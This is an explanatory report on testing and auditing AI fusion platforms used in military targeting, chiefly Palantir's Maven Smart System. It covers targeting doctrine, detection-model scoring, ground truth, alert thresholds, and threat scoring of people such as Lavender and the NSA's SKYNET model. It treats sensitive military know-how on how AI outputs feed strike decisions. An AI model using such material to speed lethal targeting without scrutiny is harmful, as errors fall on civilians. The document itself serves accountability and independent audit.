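# Testing and auditing AI intelligence fusion platforms used for military targeting and threat assessment

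## What these platforms do and how their output reaches a strike decision

An intelligence fusion platform is software that combines data from many intelligence sources into one picture and helps staff act on it. Armed forces use these platforms to pick out military objects in imagery, track people and places, and pass proposed targets from the analysts who noticed them to the commanders who may order an attack. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. Testing such a platform means measuring how often its outputs are right and how often its users notice wrong outputs. An audit examines the tests as well as the software. An audit is independent if the body conducting it did not build or buy the system, does not command it, and controls the audit's scope and findings.

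The platform is formally a decision-support system. It informs or recommends a decision, and a person makes it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees, and distinguishes two jobs that AI now does in them. Intelligence processing turns raw sensor data into something an analyst can use. Target nomination proposes a person, object or place for commanders to consider attacking. A truck mislabelled during intelligence processing may waste ten minutes of an analyst's time, but if the error carries over into target nomination, it can lead to a strike on the wrong building. Testers therefore need to know where in the software intelligence processing becomes target nomination.

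### The layers of a platform

The platforms start with data feeds. In 2024, US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources through the Maven Smart System, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a public account from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites her figure and reports that CSIS's industry contacts put today's number much higher. The feeds include drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals, written documents, friendly troop records and supply data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together. Each feed has its own delay and gaps, and a platform that shows them all on one map can make them look equally current.

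A shared data model, which Palantir calls the ontology, sits above the feeds. It turns rows in separate databases into objects, such as buildings, vehicles, units and people, each with properties and links to other objects. A satellite detection, an intercepted call and a ten-year-old database entry then appear as three facts about one building. Somebody has to write the rule for when two records concern the same object. If a bad rule attaches the call to the house next door, the error passes to every later layer and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

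Detection models first find objects in live satellite or drone video, label them, and put a yellow box around each on the user's screen. Analysts then confirm or correct the labels. The company that supplies the platform may not make these models. Starting in 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery for the US government, produced the computer-vision models for Maven, while Palantir integrated the software that displays their results. A good score for either the models or the display software is therefore no evidence about the other.

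The next layer finds connections between records, such as two vehicles that keep visiting the same address, and ranks the results. A ranked list always has a top entry, even if none of its entries are real. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can call up lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and have the system sort them by strategic importance. The system also ranks the aircraft or missiles available for a strike. In public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target and compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

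Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. The Maven Smart System runs them through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which has tools for searching uploaded documents by asking questions and for building assistants that answer in plain English. A former NGA official told Manson that such models can also process thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. The model used so far has been Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over contract terms has led the Pentagon to recruit other suppliers.

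Sources disagree on how close the language model comes to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) treats it as an add-on, a convenient interface that helps other modules work together and makes no targeting recommendations itself. Klare describes commanders using Claude and Maven together to generate and rank target lists. Both accounts may be accurate for different users, since staff can build their own functions on top of the model. A tester should settle the question from the logs of the command using it, not from a general description of the product.

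The last part is the workflow, which moves a target record from one desk to the next and collects the approvals. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections by hand. How many human decisions remain depends on how the customer sets up the new system. Rozouvan, in *Special Report*, written for the defence publisher Janes after talks with Palantir staff in May 2026, concluded that parts of the software can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system makes the rest of the connection from sensor to weapon. In one example from Palantir, the platform sent a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile. The company's UK defence lead said that a human stays in the loop and that the military decides how much to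 automate. A buyer may therefore learn very little about one configuration from a test of another.

### One target, from nomination to damage assessment

The public rules for American targeting are in two documents from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes a six-phase cycle: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. *Target Development Standards* (2016) gives the detailed steps. An assessor should ask for the editions now in force. The example that follows, a long shed on the edge of a town, is invented.

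**Nomination.** A detection model draws boxes around two vehicles beside the shed and labels them missile launchers. The data model links the boxes to an existing record, which lists the building as an army repair depot, and to a radio intercept from the same street. The ranking layer moves the shed to the top of an analyst's queue, and a language model drafts a paragraph calling it a probable missile store. So far, only software has acted. The analyst reads the paragraph, looks at the image and decides to nominate the shed. This opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages for the intelligence, planning and legal material. The platform can fill in much of this material. Once the folder meets the required standard, the command's quality reviewers either send it back or put the shed on the candidate target list.

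**Target vetting** checks whether the intelligence behind a nominated target is accurate. Analysts at the intelligence agencies review the target's folder and state how confident they are that the target is what the folder claims. The software supplies the evidence they review, which is a reason to ask whether they can also see evidence from other sources.

The two documents differ on how much vetting matters. In the 2016 standards, the Joint Chiefs write that its importance "cannot be overstated" and advise against skipping it. In the 2018 doctrine, they call it optional and meant for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or possible civilian use, because vetting everything would strain the agencies. Under both, the commander may proceed without vetting, and under the 2018 doctrine the commander may also proceed after an unfavourable answer. Our shed is recorded as an "army depot",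 which does not look risky, so it could easily go unvetted even if the army had left five years ago and nobody had updated the record. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 appears to have started from a similarly outdated record. An auditor could first ask what share of the targets struck were vetted.

**Target validation** is the check that striking a vetted target serves the mission and is lawful. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a designated authority, typically a general or admiral, decides. Software can instantly compare the shed's coordinates with the no-strike list, which holds protected places such as hospitals and schools, but it will miss a clinic that opened last spring if nobody has added it to the list. The standards provide for validation twice, first for planning and later for engagement, and conditions at the site can change in between.

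**Approval and strike.** A component of the force, usually the air component, now proposes striking the shed during a particular period. The platform suggests suitable aircraft and munitions, a weapons specialist chooses, and the joint force commander approves the prioritised target list that includes the shed. A unit then receives orders, and a crew carries out the strike.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which is used for places known in advance. If the launchers seemed about to leave, staff would switch to dynamic targeting, which covers targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. They would then have to complete the same checks in the time available, which may be minutes. Rozouvan's example of the pilot and the missile shows how few actions may be left to humans at that speed.

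**Damage assessment.** After the strike, analysts estimate the physical damage to the shed, whether it can still function, and how its loss affects the larger system it belonged to. Operations staff assess whether the weapon performed as expected, and collateral damage is assessed separately. People then recommend whether to attack again. According to Klare, the software can read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The Joint Chiefs' definitions of these assessments don't require anyone to establish that the shed held launchers. A command can therefore have thorough records of what it destroyed and still be unable to work out how often it identified targets correctly.

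*Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the manual's bolded warning that failures of diligence in target development can have "negative strategic repercussions". The procedure depends on people having the time and information to challenge what is in the target folder.

### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage, which it was collecting much faster than its analysts could watch it. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, including its detection models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform that uses those models. Press reports often don't distinguish between the two, so it can be hard to tell which component a published figure describes.

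Much of the platform took shape in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began in late 2020. C4ISRNet reported that in the first exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open in commercial satellite imagery, and a Marine missile system struck it. Passing the target data took 743 minutes. By 2024, according to a general, it took less than one minute. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 20 soldiers using the system could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure only speed and staffing. CSIS writes that the system speeds up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but gives no error rate to support this.

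Use of the system has spread quickly since then. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. By March 2026 every combatant command had it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps then opened accounts from 1 October to authorised personnel at every level of the commands covered. The contract ceiling is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

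On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A programme of record is formally approved and has its own permanent place in the budget. The imagery part of Maven had held that status since 2023, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract*. Feinberg's memo also gave the Chief Digital and AI Office sole oversight of the platform, a role it had shared with the NGA. The office has been called the Super Intelligence Office since November, according to Newsroom America. For the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon has requested a combined $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a companion battle-management platform.

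Maven is also no longer only a targeting tool. It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and Stanley said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Most of its 100,000 users may therefore never work on targeting, so average satisfaction or reliability figures across all of them would be a poor guide to how it performs in a strike cell.

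The system became famous for a claim about the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cited experts who put the opening attack at roughly twice the scale of the 2003 "Shock and Awe" assault on Iraq. These comparisons are hard to reconcile, because if the 2003 assault was half as large, the tenfold gain must refer to something other than the number of targets hit in a day. CSIS does not explain what. Over 38 days, the total passed 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day.

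A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Planners build databases of thousands of possible targets before a war starts, so many of the sites struck on the first day may have been validated months earlier. The count also does not show how many nominations began with the software, how many were checked again before the attack, or how many were correct. Defense One argues, from the Minab case, that the system let targeting run faster than people could check it. That is plausible, but a single strike, with findings from a preliminary investigation, cannot establish it for the whole campaign.

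Other armed forces use the same or related software. NATO allies have access to the Maven Smart System. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target more broadly than American doctrine does, so the United States has formally reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations. Results scored under one definition may therefore need rescoring under the other. Ukraine has used MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that Wood and colleagues describe as having much the same layers, and Clearview AI has offered it face-recognition software. Israel's army has used several targeting systems in Gaza, including Lavender, which scored individual people.

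### Four terms for scoring an output

Suppose a detection model searches 1,000 sheds for missile launchers. The counts below are invented, for illustration only.

| | Model flags the shed | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers inside | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No launchers inside | 24 | 956 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of a model's flags that are correct, here 16 of 40, or 40 percent. Recall is the share of the real items that the model finds, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The base rate is the share of all the items searched that are real, here 20 of 1,000, or 2 percent.

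The model gives the right answer for 972 of the 1,000 sheds, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 97 percent accurate. But a model that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate. More than half of the model's flags are wrong, largely because so few sheds hold launchers. If only 2 sheds in 1,000 held launchers and the model behaved exactly as before towards full and empty sheds, about 6 percent of its flags would be right. Precision measured on a tank range, where tanks are plentiful, will therefore not hold in a city, where they are rarer.

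Every figure in the table also depends on knowing which 20 sheds held launchers. This is the ground truth, the best available independent knowledge of what was there, and testers score the outputs against it. In an exercise, the organisers have it because they parked the vehicles. In war it is scarce, especially for sheds the model did not flag, because nobody has a particular reason to visit them. An analyst's click confirming a yellow box is a weak substitute for ground truth, because the analyst has usually seen the same image as the model, with the model's label already on it.

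### Three meanings of independence

The word "independent" turns up constantly in discussions of these platforms, with at least three senses that are worth keeping apart.

Two pieces of evidence have *source independence* if they rest on separate observations. If the folder on our shed holds the satellite detection, the intercept and a report that an ally wrote after looking at the same satellite image, it has only two independent sources, though it appears to have three. Intelligence staff call this circular reporting, and it can arise in many ways on a platform that gathers records from 179 feeds.

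*Supplier independence* is the government's freedom to run, test, change and replace the software without the company's consent. In a Marine Corps message that Vincent quotes, officials describe the Maven Smart System as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform whose data belongs to the Defense Department. Owning the data helps, but the description does not specify who may inspect the code or run a test unannounced. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has admitted that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor" for its language model and could not quickly switch. In August 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reported on a memo that directed agencies to find uses for Palantir's software but did not mention the justifications required for awards without competition. Agencies under such orders are in a weak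 position to reject the software.

*Assessor independence* concerns who does the judging. Stanley's office runs the Maven Smart System, and Stanley has described what it produces as "magic on the battlefield". The office may well test the software carefully, and it knows the software better than most outsiders ever will, but it would still be testing its own programme. The same would be true if the Pentagon replaced Palantir and left the office to assess the successor. Even an outside auditor with full powers can mistake one satellite image for two independent pieces of evidence if it has reached the folder by two different routes.

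## Measuring how often the detection models are right

The detection models are the most testable part of a fusion platform, because whether a vehicle was in an image is a matter of fact. Published scores are still hard to interpret because they depend on what the testers counted as an error, which images they chose, how they determined what the images contained, and the minimum confidence score for a detection to count.

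### What counts as an error

A detection model gives each box it draws a class label, such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model may put the wrong label on a real object. Labelling a T-72 tank as a T-90 makes no difference to a commander who would attack either, but labelling a crane lorry as a missile launcher may get the driver killed. The model may also draw a box around empty ground. If an analyst notices this error, it wastes a few seconds of their time.

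A misplaced bounding box barely affects a count of vehicles in a depot, but it matters a great deal if the software takes the coordinates for a weapon from it. A missed launcher survives and can fire, and a missed bus beside a target is left out of the estimate of civilian harm. Duplicates, where the model counts one tank twice, can make a platoon look like a company. After a strike, a leftover duplicate can look like a surviving target.

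A single accuracy figure gives every error the same weight. Two models that each make 20 errors in 200 checks (invented numbers) are both 90 percent accurate, even if one confuses two types of tank and the other confuses buses with launchers.

Officials choosing between models can miss such differences even when they have precision and recall scores, according to Freeman and Kerr (2023) in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, a report for the Pentagon's operational test office. Their team planted known errors in image classifiers and asked a small pilot group to pick the right model for a task. People chose correctly more often when they saw a matrix of each model's mistakes than when they saw a scatter plot, although both came with the same numerical scores. The participants nevertheless said they had relied on the numbers. The pilot was too small to support firm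 conclusions, but a table of which classes a model confuses takes little work to produce, and an assessor should ask for one.

Testers also need a rule for deciding whether a box is in the right place. They usually divide the area that the model's box shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A common pass mark is 0.5, and a stricter convention averages the results over ten pass marks from 0.5 to 0.95.

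*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem with scoring detections by box overlap. The ground-truth boxes for tanks included the gun barrel, but models trained on civilian pictures sometimes left it out. For example, if a tank seen from the side has a 7-metre hull and 2.5 metres of barrel in front, a box that fits the hull perfectly scores 7/9.5, or 0.74. The model has found the tank, but the detection passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75.

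Most research papers report mean average precision, or mAP. To compute it, testers lower the confidence cut-off step by step, record the precision at each level of recall, average those values for each class, and then average across classes. mAP is useful for ranking models, but it is not the share of detections that are right. It also doesn't describe performance at any particular cut-off, so a command cannot use it to predict how many false alarms its analysts will see.

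### Choosing the test images

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. If some go into the training data and others into the test, the model can do well because it has already seen almost the same images. Testers should therefore separate the two sets by site and date, and keep the test images away from the supplier. They also need new images from time to time, since a supplier that sees its score after every update will gradually tune its model to the test.

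Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of off-the-shelf detectors, none of them a fielded military system, on images from STORE, a European defence project. STORE had filmed people, armoured vehicles and civilian cars in France and Norway, and only its partners hold the recordings, so no public model can have trained on them. The best detector reached an average precision of about 29 percent at the 0.5 pass mark. On small objects seen from a drone (under about 32 by 32 pixels), no model got above 10 percent on the stricter measure.

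In their test set, all the drone footage came from France and all the ground-level footage from Norway, a flaw that is easy to introduce by accident. The untuned models did worse on the drone footage, but, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can tell from these data how much of the gap comes from the viewpoint and how much from the place. They also had to merge tanks and cars into one "vehicle" class, because the civilian training data had no military classes. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the test could not measure how often a model mistakes a car for a tank.

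A targeting test has to measure how often the model mistakes civilian objects for military targets, so it needs plenty of civilian look-alikes, such as crane lorries, fuel tankers and farm machinery. It also needs many scenes with no targets, because precision, the share of detections that are correct, depends on how common targets are in the test data.

Before labelling the images, testers have to decide whether "tank" means only a real tank or anything shaped like one. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank that the organisers had put there for it to find. In a war, the same detection could lead an army to waste a missile on an enemy decoy. The dataset in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) has separate classes for metal and plastic tanks, and for metal and plastic missile vehicles. With labels like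 these, a tester can count how often a model mistakes a plastic tank for a metal one.

No tester will think of every condition beforehand. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explores using vision-language models, which link pictures to words, to search for systematic failures in image classifiers. Such a search might reveal, for example, that a classifier fails whenever vehicles stand beside water. The researchers tried the method on military vehicles and dog breeds, and caution that pictures of military vehicles are scarcer and show less varied surroundings, which could affect the results.

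### Establishing what was really there

People have to label the images from real operations, and they make mistakes. Katrina Manson, who has written a book on Project Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that the project first used volunteers from the armed services. Their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then did the work with varying success. The NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, and Manson says problems remain.

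Labeling errors limit how accurately a test can measure a model's error rate. In a hypothetical test where 2 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to be wrong 2 percent of the time, and adding more images won't show that its error rate is below 1 percent. Two people should label each image separately, without seeing the model's boxes, and the testers should report how often the two labelers disagree. Checking a sample of the labels against better evidence than the image, such as a site visit or a sharper photograph taken the same day, also helps.

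Missed objects are the hardest errors to count. If the labellers look only at places the model flagged, they can work out its precision but not its recall. To estimate recall, somebody has to do the slow work of searching a random sample of whole images, including those where the model found nothing. The first thing to look for in a supplier's test report is whether this search was done, because without it the recall figure is a guess.

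### Setting the alert threshold

The software shows a user only the boxes with a confidence score above a threshold. The table gives invented results for one model and one set of images containing 100 launchers.

| Threshold | Launchers found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 5 | 89% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 60 | 54% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 90 | 810 | 10% | 90% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise precision of 89 percent and recall of 90 percent by measuring each at a different threshold, but no user would get both at once. Testers should choose the threshold before the test, using images that are not in the test set, and report both figures at that threshold. If users can change the threshold, the test should cover the settings they actually use.

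The right threshold depends on where the command is fighting. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson relays an argument that US forces would tolerate more errors in a Pacific naval war than in a city, because civilian ships would have had time to leave. On that reasoning, a command might set a low threshold at sea and a high one on land. But a high threshold for every class would hide buses and ambulances from those who most need to see them. It would be safer to set a separate threshold for each class, high for launchers and low for anything civilian.

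A threshold can also stop working when conditions change. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. With data from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence was 90 percent. A threshold chosen using data from the first sensor would probably have let most of those errors through.

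### Results for each condition

Maven's history is evidence that results from one theatre do not transfer to another. Its team had trained the early models largely on drone footage from the Middle East. According to Manson, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower when the team used the models in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, puts the success rate in Afghanistan at 70 percent.

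The models failed again in Ukraine in 2022, when their detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for damage assessment. The scores began to recover after the team gathered new satellite images and had the vendors retrain the models. Manson points out that this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

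Retraining a detector for one condition can worsen its performance in another. When Liezenga and colleagues retrained one detector on civilian drone footage, its average precision rose from 17.5 to 27.1 percent on drone views but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 percent on ground-level views. The combined score barely changed, from 27.1 to 26.7 percent, so reporting only that score would have concealed both effects.

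A test that covers too few conditions can also hide an improvement. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. It scored 86.6 mAP on similar photographs and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage. They then trained a second version with extra pictures, in which an image-editing model had added camouflage to the vehicles. This version scored 69.9 on the real camouflaged vehicles and 87.7 on uncamouflaged ones. A test with only uncamouflaged vehicles would have shown almost no difference between the two versions and missed the 13-point improvement.

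These were close-up photographs taken from the ground. The vehicles were generally visible, and the difficulty was identifying their type, so the figures do not apply to satellite imagery. Camouflage is also a problem in the field. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, said in a 2026 Air Force Times article that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were camouflaged.

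Performance records from real use can also mislead because they leave out periods when operators had switched the models off. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of the Maven Smart System in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, reports that soldiers saw the algorithms get worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve them. The programme hired MORSE Corporation to test continuously. The study also reports that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. This was sensible, but it removes the worst conditions from any statistics collected in use. An assessor should ask for a record of when and why users turned the models off.

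There appear to be no official public precision or recall figures for Maven's current detection models under any condition. Manson says the project has collected an enormous amount of imagery of Chinese vessels since 2023 and that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with only one camera, a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking. The 2026 studies of other models can help a tester decide which conditions to include, but they are not evidence of how well Maven performs.

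### How many checks are enough

Suppose a tester checks 200 randomly chosen detections and finds 20 errors. The observed error rate is 10 percent, but another 200 would probably give a slightly different result. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far off the observed rate might be: if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

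(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of checks and z is 1.96. For 20 errors in 200 checks, the interval runs from about 6.6 to 14.9 percent. The result is therefore compatible both with a supplier's promise of 7 percent and with a critic's estimate of 14 percent.

A test that finds no errors can only set an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n checks in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. It takes about 300 error-free checks to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and the tester would have needed about 475 checks to keep it below 1 percent. The number of checks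 has to be fixed in advance, because a tester who can stop at any time can stop when the results happen to look good.

Both calculations assume that the checks are independent, but frames from the same video are not. The STORE drone footage that Liezenga and colleagues used consists of 654 frames from 13 videos. A model that misses a tank under a tree in one frame will probably miss it in the next. For predicting performance somewhere new, the useful sample size may be closer to 13 than to 654, so a test report should give both numbers.

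Reporting results separately for each condition requires many more checks. Three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two sensors make 18 combinations, and 300 error-free checks for each come to 5,400. To show the same for missed launchers, the tester would need 5,400 independent views of real launchers, which no test range is likely to provide. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) accept that an AI system may need thousands of test cases where a physical system needs few, and they consider the extra testing justified given the possible consequences of a failure in combat.

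Freeman and Kerr describe a way to run fewer tests, called design of experiments. The tester picks combinations of factors that make it possible to separate the effect of each factor without testing every combination. A sparse design can miss a fault that appears only in one combination, such as infrared images of snow. It would make sense to test most heavily the combinations in which the command expects to fight.

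### The comparison with soldiers

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 percent of the time, or 30 percent in snow. Two other accounts of the Bloomberg report, in Air Force Times and the newsletter item *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, refer to "objects" rather than tanks. Air Force Times also puts the lowest figure below 30 percent, in bad weather or poor visibility generally.

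These figures are out of date because vendors have since retrained the models. They were also hard to use at the time, because none of the three accounts gives the number of images, how long the soldiers had to look, or whether the 60 percent figure is precision or recall. For example, if the snow figure came from a test in which the software identified 6 of 20 tanks, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 52 percent.

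It was still right to compare the software with people, because unaided analysts make mistakes too. Manson describes five people who watched drone video all day and missed a lot of what it showed. She also says Maven's team found it hard to judge whether the algorithms were better, partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

In a fair comparison, analysts and software work from the same images at the same resolution, and testers score both by the same rules. The analysts should have as much time as they would on a normal shift, because that is the work the software is meant to take over. An analyst who can study one picture at leisure will do better than one in the sixth hour of watching a video feed.

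Maven's team objected that the comparison was unfair to the software, because algorithms could search far more territory than people and then pass what they found to a human for checking. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't make the error rate less important. A tester can report the area searched per hour alongside the errors and leave the command to weigh the two.

Separate averages for soldiers and software also don't show whether the software adds anything. Suppose soldiers find 84 of 100 tanks and the software finds 60. Together they could find anywhere from 84, if the software finds only tanks the soldiers also found, to 100, if it finds all 16 they missed. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, but that during one live raid an algorithm detected a person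 hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Testers should therefore record results for each object and report how many objects only humans found and how many only the software found.

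## Testing threat scores for people and places

Some targeting software scores how likely a person is to belong to an armed group, or how likely an attack is in a district this week. Testers can calculate precision and recall for these predictions, but they have far more trouble finding out what the right answers were than they do when software identifies objects in images. If two testers disagree about whether an image shows a tank, a sharper image can settle the matter, but no image can settle these predictions.

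Before testing threat scores for people, testers have to agree on whom the scores should identify. In Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of an Israeli system published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, a source asks whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong and has left, counts as an operative. Testers who answer differently will get different error rates from the same list of names.

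Members and attacks are also rare, which makes it hard to keep false alarms down. Acting on a prediction can also destroy the evidence needed to judge it. A strike may kill a suspect before anyone has established who he was. If a warning prompts a commander to send reinforcements and the attackers then stay home, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

### A rare trait in a large population

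Suppose an army scores 1,000,000 adults, of whom 1 percent, or 10,000, belong to an armed group. All the figures in this example are invented. The model has a recall of 90 percent, so it flags 9,000 of the members. Its false-alarm rate, the share of non-members it flags, is only 1 percent, but there are 990,000 non-members, so it flags 9,900 of them. Precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or 48 percent, which means more than half of the people flagged are not members.

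In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

With a base rate of 0.1 percent, precision would be only 8 percent. A supplier who quotes only recall and a false-alarm rate therefore has not told the buyer what share of the flagged people are members.

The army can change the list by moving the threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Members flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
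|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 6,000 | 990 | 86% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 40,100 people to the list, of whom only 500, or 1.2 percent, are members. This is hardly better than picking adults at random. Testers should report precision separately for the people added each time the threshold is lowered, because the average for the whole list overstates the share of members among them.

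The US National Security Agency (NSA) searched phone records for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The search covered about 55 million phones, according to NSA slides from June 2012 that appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). The analysts knew of seven couriers. They trained a model on six of them and on randomly chosen phones, tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each courier. At a threshold where the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other phones. That rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, though the slides describe such rates as "very low".

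The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent. At that rate, the model would still wrongly flag 4,400 phones. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a hypothetical and probably generous number, the improved model would flag 500 of them and have a precision of about 10 percent.

Neither error rate is reliable. The miss rate is based on seven couriers from one organisation, who may have behaved more like each other than like other couriers. The false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent comes from a test on 100,000 phones, so it represents only eight false alarms. The analysts also kept a new example only if it had "interesting" travel patterns, so they chose examples partly by the behaviour the model was meant to detect. The choice of comparison group also affected the results. An earlier, simpler method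 did much worse when the analysts tested it against phones that had not left Afghanistan and Pakistan, the population they meant to search.

When the analysts ran the improved model on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest scorers were already under surveillance. A random 500 would be expected to include fewer than one, so the ranking was clearly better than chance. It may have been a good way to choose which phones to examine next, but it was a poor basis for conclusions about the other 479. Even surveillance reflects only an earlier suspicion, often by the same agency. One of the highest scorers was an Al Jazeera journalist, whom a slide lists as a member of al-Qaeda. He has "absolutely" denied this, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who interviews militants may well travel like a courier. The slides do not show that any score led to a strike.

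### Calibration and attack warnings

A model is calibrated if events it rates as 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. To check this, testers group the forecasts by stated probability and count how often the predicted event happened in each group. Here is an invented record of 1,000 forecasts, each for one district and one week.

| Stated chance of attack | Forecasts | Attacks | Observed rate |
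|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 30% | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 80% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The model's attack probabilities are accurate for quiet districts but too high for dangerous ones. Most of its 80 percent warnings are not followed by an attack, so a commander who moved troops on every one would usually move them needlessly.

The Brier score turns such a record into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

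Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the attack happened and 0 if it did not. An 80 percent warning adds 0.04 to the sum if the attack comes and 0.64 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score.

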